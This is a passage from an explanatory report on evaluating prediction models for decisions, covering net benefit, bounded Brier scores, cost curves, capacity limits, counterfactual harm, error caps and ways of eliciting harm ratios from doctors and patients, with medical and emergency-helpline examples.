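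Flores and colleagues accept the complaint about irrelevant thresholds but reject the conclusion that proper scoring rules are unsuitable. They propose averaging regret only over the thresholds that people could plausibly use. For a range of 5% to 20%, the evaluator first raises every prediction below 5% to 5% and lowers every prediction above 20% to 20%. Patients with predicted risks of 30% and 90% then count the same, which is harmless because anyone with a threshold in the range would act on both. The evaluator then calculates the Brier score of these clipped predictions, subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same clipping, and divides by the width of the range. A similar procedure works for log loss.

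They then repeated the 2017 simulation, in which 20% of patients had the condition. Five of its eight tests and policies are enough to show the pattern. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Test or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score for 5%–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
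| Act on everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Act on no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the highly sensitive test below acting on no one, although the test has the highest net benefit at a 5% threshold. The bounded score ranks the test first. Its ranking differs from the one at 5% only in placing acting on everyone behind the highly specific test. Acting on everyone is a good policy at 5% but worthless at 20%, and the bounded score covers both thresholds. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers were therefore right about the ordinary Brier score, but most of the problem came from the range of thresholds, which an evaluator can change.

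The choice of range can also change which model an evaluator selects. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk for decisions about tamoxifen, a preventive drug. Experts disagree about the threshold for offering it, with proposals from 1.66% to 3%. One model used XGBoost, a common machine learning method, modified in training to suit a 2% threshold. It came last on the ordinary Brier score, with 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Within the proposed range it came first, with a score about 18% lower than theirs. It stayed first when the researchers moved the limits moderately, but eventually fell back to last as they widened the range towards all possible thresholds. A hospital using breast cancer risk to decide on a riskier treatment, with a much higher threshold, should probably choose a different model.

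Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences to find out which performance measures researchers report. Among the papers with a binary classifier, about 56% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, 79% reported AUC and 34% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules. A stronger model broadly confirmed the findings, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the percentages are approximate. Even if they are off by ten points, accuracy is still the usual measure outside health.

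### Cost curves

Computer scientists developed their own plot for the same problem, the *cost curve*, which shows the expected cost of errors instead of the benefit of decisions. Millard and colleagues compare it with the decision curve and find that one version, the *Brier curve*, contains the same information. The Brier curve also has the threshold on its horizontal axis, its height is twice the regret, and the area under it is the Brier score.

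At any one threshold, the decision curve and the Brier curve always favour the same model, but their zero points differ. Zero means acting on no one on a decision curve and making no errors on a Brier curve. Millard and colleagues think the Brier curve may suit tasks where a machine takes over from people whose decisions are assumed to be correct, such as choosing which research articles to include in a systematic review. The decision curve is easier to use for a helpline or a clinic, where acting on no one is a realistic option but making no errors is not.

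Cost curves also offer a check on calibration. In their original form, they assume that the user has found the best cut-off for each harm ratio, which makes a model look better than it will be in practice. The Brier curve assumes that the user takes the probabilities at face value and uses the threshold as the cut-off. The gap between the two curves is the loss due to poor calibration. Millard and colleagues show how to add the same comparison to a decision curve, using an upper line that marks the net benefit the model could reach with corrected probabilities. In their simulated example, the gap is large between thresholds of 10% and 60%, so correcting the probabilities would help a great deal there, without a better model.

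The two plots can rank A and B differently when someone averages over several thresholds. Suppose half the people a helpline serves have a threshold of 1% and half have a threshold of 10%. A and B then have the same average net benefit, 0.0388, but A has lower average regret, 0.01025 against 0.01055. Net benefit gives finding a case the same value at every threshold and changes only the harm of a false alarm. The Brier curve instead keeps the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a missed case constant, so a missed case matters less as the threshold rises.

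Which assumption is right depends on why the thresholds differ. Millard and colleagues discuss prostate biopsies, for which an older man may have a higher threshold because he is more likely to suffer complications and has fewer years of life to gain. The harms of a false alarm and a missed case then both change with age. Net benefit does not allow for this, and the Brier curve does so only if one harm falls by exactly as much as the other rises, which there is no general reason to expect. Averaging across a population therefore requires stating the harms at each threshold explicitly. This is not necessary when comparing models at a single threshold, or when choosing a model that is best at all the relevant thresholds.

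### Does net benefit need confidence intervals?

A net benefit calculated from data is an estimate, and it may be too high if the developers tested the model on the same patients they used to build it. Vickers and colleagues (2008) give the example of a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients. It will typically have an AUC of about 0.70 on those patients, though it cannot predict anything. They also took small samples from the prostate data. In samples with only 20 cancers, the average net benefit at a threshold of 25% was 0.130, compared with a best estimate of 0.117 from the full data. Cross-validation, which repeatedly builds the model on most of the patients and tests it on the rest, lowered the average to 0.110, which is slightly too low but closer to the full-data estimate.

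Even a fair test leaves some uncertainty due to chance, and statisticians disagree about how to handle it. The 2019 guide argues that confidence intervals and p-values have little place in choosing between models. For example, suppose a person hurrying home can take either of two buses, whose recorded journeys average 30 and 35 minutes. They should take the faster bus even if the difference is not statistically significant, because they have to take one and have no reason to prefer the slower.

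In the helpline example, A's net benefit is 0.040 and B's is 0.039 for a buyer with a threshold of 5%. If A and B are the same model with different cut-offs, a test would need about 29,000 calls for a difference of that size to be statistically significant. At a threshold of 2%, where the difference is larger, it would need about 1,100. A buyer at 5% who kept B until the difference was statistically significant would probably be using the worse system in the meantime, perhaps for years.

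The bus argument is sound if the choice is unavoidable, the options cost the same and it is easy to switch later. Replacing an established practice often meets none of these conditions. The 2008 paper acknowledges that clinicians may want to be sure a new model is unlikely to make outcomes worse before they abandon their current practice, and that an interval can help show whether more research is worthwhile.

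*Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2024) offers a method that people on either side can use. It starts from a *prior*, which describes what the analyst believes about the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity before seeing the data. By default, every value is equally likely. The method updates these beliefs with the observed counts, draws thousands of plausible combinations of the three quantities, and calculates the net benefit of every policy for each. The share of combinations in which a model has the higher net benefit is the probability that it is the better choice.

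Cruz and Korthauer applied this to the ADNEX data, from 2,403 women, 980 of whom had cancer. At the 6% threshold, the estimated difference in net benefit between using the model and operating on everyone was 0.014, with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.009 and 0.018. The probability that the model was better than both operating on everyone and operating on no one was over 99.9%. The separate intervals for the model and for operating on everyone overlap, which is misleading because both net benefits depend on how many of the women have cancer. They rise and fall together, so the difference between them is much more certain than either one. An evaluator who wants to report uncertainty should therefore give an interval for the difference between two policies.

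At a threshold of 41% the answer was less clear. Cruz and Korthauer compared ADNEX with a hypothetical existing test with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 88%. The model's estimated advantage was only 0.003, and the probability that it was really better was 74%. Cruz and Korthauer do not say whether to switch to the model on this evidence. Someone who cares only about the expected result should switch, provided the model costs no more to use, but someone who is averse to risk might keep the old test until more data arrive.

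They also estimate the *expected value of perfect information*, which is the average net benefit lost, because of the remaining uncertainty, by choosing the policy that looks best now instead of the one that is truly best. Across the thresholds they considered, it was at most about 0.003, or three cancers found for every 1,000 decisions. A small clinic might reasonably ignore a loss of that size. For a health service that makes 10,000 such decisions a year, it could amount to 30 cancers, which may well justify another study even if the service adopts the model in the meantime.

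The choice of method matters most when the condition is rare. In simulations with a prevalence of 1% and a model that discriminated poorly, a standard resampling method produced 95% intervals that almost never contained the true net benefit at a threshold of 75%. Few or none of the simulated patients had a predicted risk that high, so the method gave a net benefit of zero with no uncertainty. The Bayesian intervals were slightly too wide. But with so few patients above the threshold, they depend heavily on the prior, and an analyst should check whether a different prior would change the decision.

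## Decisions that a single harm ratio does not describe

A single harm ratio does not describe decisions that involve more than two actions, errors of unequal severity, or harms that depend on what else the system decides. Sometimes adding a few thresholds solves this problem. In other cases, no amount of data can show which policy fits the trade-off people want.

### More than two actions

So far the helpline has either sent an ambulance or left the caller at home. Suppose it can also offer a clinic appointment the same day, and its managers score the harms as follows:

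| Action | Harm if it is an emergency | Harm if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Home care | 100 | 0 |
| Clinic | 40 | 1 |
| Ambulance | 0 | 5 |

There are now two thresholds. The clinic is better than home care above a probability of 1.6% (a harm ratio of 60), and the ambulance is better than the clinic above 9.1% (a harm ratio of 10). Managers who compared only home care with the ambulance would get a ratio of 20 and a threshold of 4.8%. They would then send an ambulance to a caller with a 5% risk, at an expected harm of 4.75, although the expected harm of a clinic appointment would be 2.95.

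An evaluator can calculate a net benefit for each step but cannot just add the two. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) points out that each is measured in true positives for its own step, and a true positive may be worth more in one step than in the other. Moving an emergency from home care to the clinic prevents 60 points of harm, and moving it from the clinic to an ambulance prevents another 40. Measured in the first step's true positives, the total is therefore the net benefit at 1.6% plus two-thirds of the net benefit at 9.1%. The two-thirds cannot be worked out from the thresholds, so the managers also have to specify how much harm each step prevents.

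Sometimes nobody can list the actions in advance. A doctor who sees a patient's risk of heart disease may suggest exercise, refer the patient to a stop-smoking service, prescribe drugs or just schedule more check-ups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues treat this as a continuous range of actions, each with its own threshold, and add up the benefit of true positives minus the harm of false positives over all of them. The user supplies a weighting function that gives the importance of each threshold t:

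importance = 1 / (1/B + 1/H)

B and H are the benefit and harm from the threshold formula, and the smaller of the two mostly determines how important a threshold is. In preventing heart disease, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues expect B to be 5 to 15 years of healthy life and H to be 0.1 to 1 year, so a threshold's importance depends mostly on the harm of needless treatment.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on two models built with data from the long-running Framingham Heart Study in the US. One model used only facts a patient can quickly supply, such as age and smoking status, and the other used more predictors. For lifestyle advice and monitoring, they chose a weighting that rises towards a 10% risk, where British doctors start prescribing statins, and is zero above it. The fuller model scored 8.2 and the simpler one 7.7, in true positives per 100 people. The weighting came from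 a discussion with one clinician, and another might have drawn a different curve. Readers also can't tell from a single total whether one model is better for advice and another for drugs, so the researchers want it reported alongside the decision curve. The helpline has only three actions, so two thresholds are simpler and easier to defend than a weighting curve.

### Missed cases that differ in severity

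An emergency might be a heart attack or a broken hip. Suppose missing a heart attack is as bad as 99 needless trips and missing a broken hip is as bad as nine. The thresholds for sending an ambulance are then 1% and 10%, so an ambulance should go to a caller with a 2% chance of a heart attack but not to one with the same chance of a broken hip. A model that reports only a 2% chance of "an emergency" does not distinguish these callers, so it needs to give a probability for each outcome.

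One threshold per outcome is enough if each outcome calls for its own action, but here the same ambulance serves both. A caller with a 0.6% chance of a heart attack and a 5% chance of a broken hip is below both thresholds, so a system that checked them separately would not send an ambulance. It should send one, because the expected benefit, measured in needless trips, is 0.006 × 99 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.04, and the expected harm is 0.94.

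This approach requires the model to be calibrated for every outcome, including rare ones with few examples to learn from. A less demanding option is to count only the severe outcome, as the 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues does with high-grade prostate cancer. Finding anything less serious then adds nothing to the model's net benefit.

### Limited capacity

If the helpline has only 60 ambulances for its 1,000 callers, it cannot follow all 200 of System A's recommendations. If dispatchers send ambulances in the order the calls come in, following A would reach about 14 emergencies and following B would reach 40. At a threshold of 2%, A's net benefit drops from 0.045 to 0.013 while B's stays at 0.040, so a buyer who would have chosen A should now choose B.

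In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) call the net benefit that remains under such a limit the *realized net benefit*, and give formulas for calculating it before a hospital starts using a model. They distinguish an absolute limit, such as three intensive care beds, from a relative one, where the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the lost net benefit, but a false alarm in a converted bed carries a higher penalty, so in effect the extra beds have a higher threshold.

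When a fixed number of places will all be filled from the top of a ranked list, the harm ratio doesn't affect which model is better. Each extra true positive means one fewer false positive, so the better model puts more people who need help on the list. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit ranks models in the same order as "precision at K", the share of the K selected people who needed the action. The harm ratio still matters for deciding how many places to pay for.

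Emergency calls arrive one at a time, so a dispatcher must decide on each without knowing who will call next. One solution is to add the expected harm of displacing someone to the harm of every trip. Suppose each trip, needed or not, has a 10% chance of depriving another emergency of an ambulance. A buyer's threshold of 2% would then rise to about 12%.

The harm of displacing someone depends on how busy the service is. *Facilitating Safe Discharge Through Predicting Disease Progression in Moderate Coronavirus Disease 2019* deals with this by testing models over a range of thresholds. At thresholds above 15%, a model using only clinical information seemed to be better than admitting everyone. (The paper equates 15% with about seven needless admissions for each needed one, though the formula gives 5.7.) Adding any one of three blood markers extended the useful range down to 5%, a threshold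 that suits a hospital with spare beds. The hospital then needs a way to change its threshold as the wards fill up.

### Harm caused and harm allowed

Many people think it is worse to kill a patient with a treatment than to let one die by withholding it. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, express this by sorting patients according to what would happen to them with and without treatment:

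| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive if treated | Treatment is harmless | Treatment is useful |
| Would die if treated | Treatment is harmful | Treatment is useless |

A table that assigns one value to each of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives cannot express the preference, because it records only whether the system acted and whether the patient needed treatment. Treating a patient who would have survived untreated counts as a false alarm, whether the treatment does nothing or kills her. Recording the patient's actual outcome instead of her need does not help, because a patient who dies after treatment gets the same entry whether the treatment killed her or failed to save her.

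We could give false alarms an average harm if we knew how many patients were in each group, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Suppose that in a large randomised trial 60% of patients survive without a drug and 70% survive with it. The drug might save ten patients in every 100 and kill none, or save 40 and kill 30, and the trial results would be the same. Someone who thinks causing a death is as bad as allowing one does not need to know which is true, since ten more people survive either way. Someone who thinks causing a death is 1.5 times as bad should use the drug in the first case, where the net benefit is 10, and refuse it in the second, where it is 40 − 1.5 × 30 = −5. They could not find out which case they are in by running a larger trial. The number of patients killed can only be narrowed to between zero and 30 in every 100, so statisticians call it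 *partially identified*.

Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore look for the policy whose worst case is least bad compared with some benchmark. They applied this to 5,735 intensive care patients, of whom 2,184 had a right heart catheter, a diagnostic tube inserted into the artery to the lungs. The catheter raised deaths within 30 days by an estimated 4.5 percentage points overall, though it may have saved some patients. With equal weights on deaths caused and deaths not prevented, a simple rule would use the catheter for patients with less than a 50% chance of surviving two months, unless they had asked not to be resuscitated. When the benchmark was "never use the catheter", raising the weight on deaths caused led the rule to assign the catheter to fewer patients, and eventually to none. The rules were less extreme when the benchmark was an ideal policy made with knowledge of each patient's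 group. The choice of benchmark is therefore a second value judgement, and probably harder to explain to patients than the choice of weights.

Koch and Imai (2025) show in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that, without further assumptions, data can rank policies only if the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the result of one action. When there are only two actions, any loss of this form ranks policies in the same way as an ordinary table of actions and results. A preference that goes beyond such a table therefore cannot be fully estimated without an extra assumption, such as that the treatment never kills anyone.

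When a system chooses among three or more actions, its designer can use some penalties that an ordinary cost table cannot express but that can still be estimated from data. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release, supervise or detain someone before trial. The judge may regret detaining a person who would have committed no crime if released. That regret depends on the result of one alternative at a time, so it can be estimated. An extra penalty for releasing someone whom supervision would have kept from crime depends jointly on the results of release and supervision, so data cannot determine it. The designer of a system with graded actions can therefore penalise unnecessarily harsh ones without running into the catheter problem.

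Critics also doubt that such preferences make sense. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three options for tuberculosis, with results ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

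At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that harms fewer people than it helps could go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing. This is partly because the rule counts how many patients are worse off and ignores by how much. All three options have the same average rank, 3.5.

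Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the preferences are consistent if we define them over everything that could have happened to a patient, not just what did. Preferences can become circular when the standard of comparison changes with the pair of options on offer. They also answer an objection from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who showed that such a preference could lead someone playing Russian roulette to choose a one-in-six chance of death over one in seven. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to bail. If one in six people released are rearrested, compared with one in seven of those who must pay cash bail, a judge might still reasonably prefer release, because the state should be slow to impose burdens on people who do not need them.

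This is a good defence of the preference's consistency, but it does not remove the main drawback. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen in this way will generally let more people die than one chosen to maximise survival. In the catheter study, likewise, a policy that rarely used the catheter had higher expected mortality than the one with equal weights. Anyone who wants an AI system to treat harm caused as worse than harm allowed should therefore say how many extra deaths they would accept. They also cannot rely on watching the system to check that it weighs harm this way, because Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that behaviour alone does not reveal how much harm a system's internal model attributes to its decisions.

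### Very large harms at tiny probabilities

Suppose a system can shut down a chemical plant when it suspects a leak that could kill thousands, and the operators think missing such a leak is a million times worse than a needless shutdown. The formula still works and gives a threshold of about one in a million, but the operators cannot check that the model's probabilities are calibrated at that level.

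To check, they would have to follow up the occasions when the model gave a probability below one in a million. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, give the minimum number of cases needed to show that an error rate is below a limit α, if there are no errors at all among them:

cases needed = log δ / log(1 − α)

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a limit of one in a million and a δ of 10%, the operators would need 2.3 million occasions without a leak. If there were one leak, they would need about 3.9 million. The Copenhagen study of emergency calls had 169,049 calls. Even if none of them had concerned a cardiac arrest, the study could have shown only that the rate of cardiac arrest was below about one in 73,000.

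A very large service might collect a few million cases, but these would confirm only the average rate in that group under the conditions at the time. For a disaster that has never happened, there are no cases to learn from. Probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in ten million look the same on a calibration plot but require opposite decisions.

If nobody can trust the model to recognise a risk below one in a million, a harm ratio of a million amounts to an instruction to act every time. The operators would do better to state that instruction as a rule for a narrow class of warnings, so that people can argue about it openly. The drawback is that the rule ignores real differences in probability, and a plant that shuts down at every suspicion may not be able to stay open.

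### Capping one error

An organisation can cap one type of error and minimise the other instead of stating a ratio. Messoudi and Mansar study a cap on the *false omission rate*, the share of missed cases among those a system lets through. They tested models that return a score instead of text, and some specialist models, on six datasets. The tasks included blocking harmful messages, detecting attempts to hijack an AI system's instructions, and discarding irrelevant search results. When a case was uncertain, the system had to take the safe action, such as blocking the message, because no human was available to ask.

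They compared three ways of choosing the cut-off. The naive way uses the cap itself, so a 5% cap means letting through everything that scores below 5%. This would be safe if the scores were calibrated. The empirical way picks the cut-off with the fewest false alarms among those that met the cap on a sample of labelled cases. The third, Learn Then Test, tries cut-offs in an order fixed beforehand and accepts each one only if a statistical test shows it meets the cap. It has at most a 10% chance of accepting any cut-off that breaks the cap. They tried each method 282 times, with caps from 5% to 50%.

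| Method | Attempts with a measurable error rate | Share of these over the cap | Average excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 |

Learn Then Test kept to the cap far more often, but in the other 129 attempts it found no acceptable cut-off, so the system would have had to block everything. With a 5% cap it succeeded in only 10 of 47 attempts. The guarantee also assumes that cases after deployment resemble the labelled sample.

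A cap is attractive because nobody has to agree on how bad each error is, and an auditor can check it without trusting the model's probabilities. But a cap limits the average risk among the people let through, while a threshold limits the risk of each one. The same cap can therefore imply very different harm ratios. Suppose the helpline has a perfectly calibrated model and may keep callers at home as long as no more than 5% of them have an emergency:

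| | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for 800 of the callers | 1% | 4% |
| Risk for the other 200 | 20% | 10% |
| Emergencies if all 1,000 stay at home | 48 (4.8%) | 52 (5.2%) |
| What the system does | Keeps everyone at home | Sends the 200 at higher risk |
| Implied harm ratio | Below 4 | From 9 to 24 |

At the weekend the helpline sends 200 ambulances to reach 20 emergencies, but on a weekday it refuses to send 200 to reach 40. No one who weighed the two errors consistently would want both. This happens because the many low-risk callers on a weekday bring down the average, which leaves room under the cap to refuse ambulances to high-risk callers.

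When a condition is no more common than the cap, the cap has no effect. In the original example, where 50 of 1,000 callers had an emergency, a 5% cap would allow the helpline to keep every caller at home. This problem does not show up in Messoudi and Mansar's test data, because between 44% and 67% of the cases were ones the system should have caught. Harmful messages are probably much rarer on most real services. An organisation that has to work with a cap should therefore use its own data to find the riskiest case it would let through, convert that case's risk into a harm ratio, and ask whether anyone would defend that ratio.

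## Asking people which errors they would accept

Someone has to supply the harm ratio, and few people have thought about one. *Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what trade-off a person accepts. Researchers have asked people to name a probability, say how many false alarms they would accept, rate their regret or choose between two systems. Each kind of answer converts into a threshold, so we can compare a person's answers with each other and with what the person does. People often answer inconsistently and don't act on what they say.

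### Naming a probability

The most direct method is to ask for the threshold. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting from two risks at which the decision is obvious, such as 2% and 98%, then counting up from one and down from the other until the doctor is no longer sure. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more has a threshold of 20% and a harm ratio of four.

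Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, asked 214 doctors at an American hospital group a question of this kind. Hospital patients can develop blood clots in their veins. Heparin injections prevent some of these clots but can cause serious bleeding, so guidelines recommend them only for patients at high risk, without specifying how high. The researchers asked what probability of a clot the doctors "would consider high risk", and the doctors answered on a slider from 0% to 10%. The median answer was 5%.

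That is also the middle of the slider, where a doctor with no firm view could easily have stopped. Another weakness is that the question doesn't mention treatment. A doctor might call a 5% risk high and still give heparin at 2%. It would have been better to ask at what risk they would start the injections.

### Counting false alarms

The same doctors also gave the largest number of patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50. Preventing one clot per 50 patients means lowering each patient's risk by two percentage points on average. According to the paper, heparin prevents 46% of clots, so the threshold is a risk of 4.3% (2%/0.46), at which heparin lowers the risk by two points.

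The paper prints 5.4% instead. An earlier version, *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (2024), put heparin's efficacy at 37%, and 2/0.37 is 5.4%. The researchers probably updated the efficacy and forgot to recalculate the threshold. After the correction, the doctors' answer is slightly closer to the study's other thresholds but still more than three times as high as most of them.

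Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, asked 200 general practitioners (GPs) in England how many urgent referrals of patients without cancer they would accept for each cancer found. The median was 33, which gives a referral threshold of 1/34, or 2.9%. This is close to the 3% at which the national guideline recommends referral, so some GPs may have been recalling the guideline rather than reporting their own values. Many answers clustered at 20, at 50 and near the maximum of 100, and 17% of the GPs would accept 90 or more.

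The two counting questions need different conversions. The GPs counted only false alarms, so we add one for the patient who has cancer. The hospital doctors counted everyone treated, so we add nothing, but they counted clots *prevented*, so we also have to account for how well the drug works. Leaving out the drug's efficacy would have put the hospital doctors' threshold at 2%.

### The average and the last person added

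Counting questions are also ambiguous, and different interpretations can lead to very different policies. Suppose the helpline's managers say they would send up to 20 ambulances for each emergency reached. If they mean the average over all ambulances, the helpline can send one to every caller, since 50 of the 1,000 have an emergency. If they mean the caller least likely to have an emergency who still gets an ambulance, the threshold is 5%, and with a good model most callers would not get one.

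A threshold concerns the risk of the last person added. System A sends 200 callers to reach 48 emergencies, or about four trips per emergency. If A and B are the same model with different cut-offs, the 140 callers A sends beyond B's 60 include only eight emergencies, or 17.5 trips per emergency. The last caller added probably has an even lower risk than the average of those 140.

Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, give a medical example. Doctors measure the blood protein CA125 when they suspect ovarian cancer, and they treat a level of 35 units per millilitre or more as abnormal. Of the women with an abnormal result, 9% have ovarian cancer, but a woman whose level is exactly 35 has a risk of only about 1%. A committee that saw only the 9% figure might believe it had accepted ten false alarms per cancer,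 when for women at the cut-off it had accepted 99.

The clot study shows the same thing. If doctors give heparin to every eligible patient with a risk of at least 1%, they treat about 140 patients for each clot or major bleed avoided. Among patients with a risk between 1% and 1.25%, they treat 365. A doctor who answered "50" may have meant the average over everyone treated. In the paper, that average is 30 if doctors treat patients with a risk above 5.4% and about 84 if they treat everyone above 1.5%. An average of 50 therefore corresponds to a threshold between 1.5% and 5.4%, which could be well below 4.3%.

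It is also a mistake to infer a threshold from the results of past decisions. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have a chance of either 1% or 75%, and black drivers of either 1% or 50%. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, even though the police apply the same threshold to both groups and it is far below both success rates. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applies the argument to medicine, where a high share of positive tests in one group does not necessarily mean that doctors require stronger evidence before testing its members.

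An interviewer can avoid the ambiguity by asking about increases, as in "Would you send 20 more ambulances to reach one more emergency?"

### Rating regret

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, ask doctors to rate their regret instead of giving counts. The doctor marks two scales from 0, for no regret, to 100, for the most regret they could feel. The first is for failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need, and the second is for giving a treatment that turned out to be unnecessary. If the answers are 60 and 30, a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is 1/(2 + 1), or 33%.

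A year later, Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, reworded the scales for terminally ill patients deciding whether to enter a hospice. One scale concerns continuing useless treatment, and the other concerns entering a hospice when treatment could still have prolonged life. A patient who answers 50 on the first and 25 on the second also has a threshold of 33%. That patient would enter the hospice once the chance of dying within six months reached 33%. The answers in both papers are hypothetical.

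The 2010 paper also proves that minimising regret leads to the same net benefit formula as maximising expected utility. Let B be the regret after a missed case and H the regret after a false alarm, and suppose that nobody regrets a correct decision. A system's average regret per person is then

B × FN/n + H × FP/n

Dividing by B makes each missed case count as one. Since H/B equals t/(1 − t), the regret becomes

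FN/n + FP/n × t/(1 − t)

A policy of acting on no one misses everybody with the condition, so its regret is (TP + FN)/n. Subtracting the system's regret from this leaves

TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

which is net benefit. A system's net benefit is therefore the regret it saves compared with acting on no one. At a threshold of 10%, sending no one has a regret of 0.050 and System A has a regret of 0.002 + 0.152/9 = 0.019, so A saves 0.031, the same figure as before.

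Because of this result, people who doubt that expected utility describes how anyone decides can still rank systems by net benefit. The result is closely related to the identity that Flores and colleagues use, but they treat regret as a calculated loss rather than an emotion. The proof does not show that marks on a scale measure the emotion correctly. To get a threshold from 60 and 30, we have to assume that 60 means twice as much regret as 30, but people may use the scale only to show which error is worse and whether the gap is large.

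The English GPs' answers suggest that they used the rating scale loosely. Kostopoulou and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how bad it is to miss a patient who should be referred and how bad it is to refer one who should not. The median difference between the two ratings was 65 points. A GP who rated the errors 100 and 35 would have a harm ratio of 2.9 and a threshold of 26%, and so would not urgently refer a patient with a one-in-four chance of cancer. A 65-point difference would match a harm ratio of 33 only if the ratings were about 67 and 2. Few people who think a missed cancer is 33 times worse than an unnecessary referral would rate it at only 67.

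When one error is much worse than the other, small slips in marking the ratings can also change the threshold substantially. Rating a missed case 100 and a false alarm 2 gives a threshold of 2%, but rating the false alarm 5 raises it to 4.8%.

Tsalatsanis and colleagues add a question about how many mistakes a doctor could tolerate, such as failing to recommend a biopsy for some number of every 20 patients who need one. The answer sets the doctor's "acceptable regret", and the method treats two policies as equivalent if they differ by less than that amount. In the paper's prostate example, with a tolerance of 0.01, a prediction model counts as no better than biopsying nobody for a doctor with a threshold of 20%. That tolerance may be sensible for a doctor with one patient, but a system that makes 10,000 such decisions a year could lose the equivalent of 100 detected cancers.

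### Gambles and choice experiments

Health economists often use the *standard gamble* to value a health condition. A person chooses between living with the condition for certain and a gamble that brings either full health or death. The interviewer varies the chance of full health until the person has no preference between the two options, and that chance becomes the value of the condition.

To get a threshold, the helpline would need a value for each of its four outcomes. These might be 0.98 for an emergency treated, 0.80 for an emergency missed, 0.99 for a needless trip and 1 for staying safely at home. The benefit of a needed trip would then be 0.18, the harm of a needless one 0.01, and the threshold 0.01/0.19, or 5.3%. If the person had valued the needless trip at 0.98, the threshold would have been 10%. Hardly anyone can say whether they would accept a 1% or a 2% risk of death to avoid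 a wasted evening in hospital, so the method is least precise about the value the helpline most needs to pin down. Tsalatsanis and colleagues also object that standard gambles take a long time, are hard to understand and can give biased results.

In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options that differ in a few characteristics, and researchers infer from the choices how much each characteristic matters. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* started with 13 possible characteristics and used a survey of 100 people to help narrow them down to four: false positives, false negatives, deaths from ovarian cancer and overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have done harm).

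In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two CT scans for bowel cancer. The "enhanced" scan found one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened, but it usually raised more false alarms. The researchers varied the number of extra false alarms between questions and recorded the largest number each participant accepted. Every false alarm led to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the researchers told participants that one in 500 of these would perforate the bowel.

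The median participant accepted 2,250 extra false alarms for the one extra cancer, a threshold of about 0.04%. At the stated rate, those colonoscopies would cause four or five perforations. For polyps, which are growths that may later turn into cancer, the paper reports only six extra false alarms per extra polyp found. (If we apply the fall in specificity only to the people without polyps, as the definition requires, the figure is 4.5 and the threshold is 18%.)

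People fear cancer more than polyps, but the design probably inflated the difference. The smallest trade offered in the cancer questions was 250 extra false alarms, so the only way to express a harm ratio like the GPs' 33 was to refuse every trade. At the other extreme, a quarter of participants accepted even the worst scan, with 4,250 extra false alarms. About a third of those who had at first accepted it changed their minds after seeing slides that emphasised the possible harms. Without those slides, the recorded preferences would have been more extreme.

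### Comparing two systems

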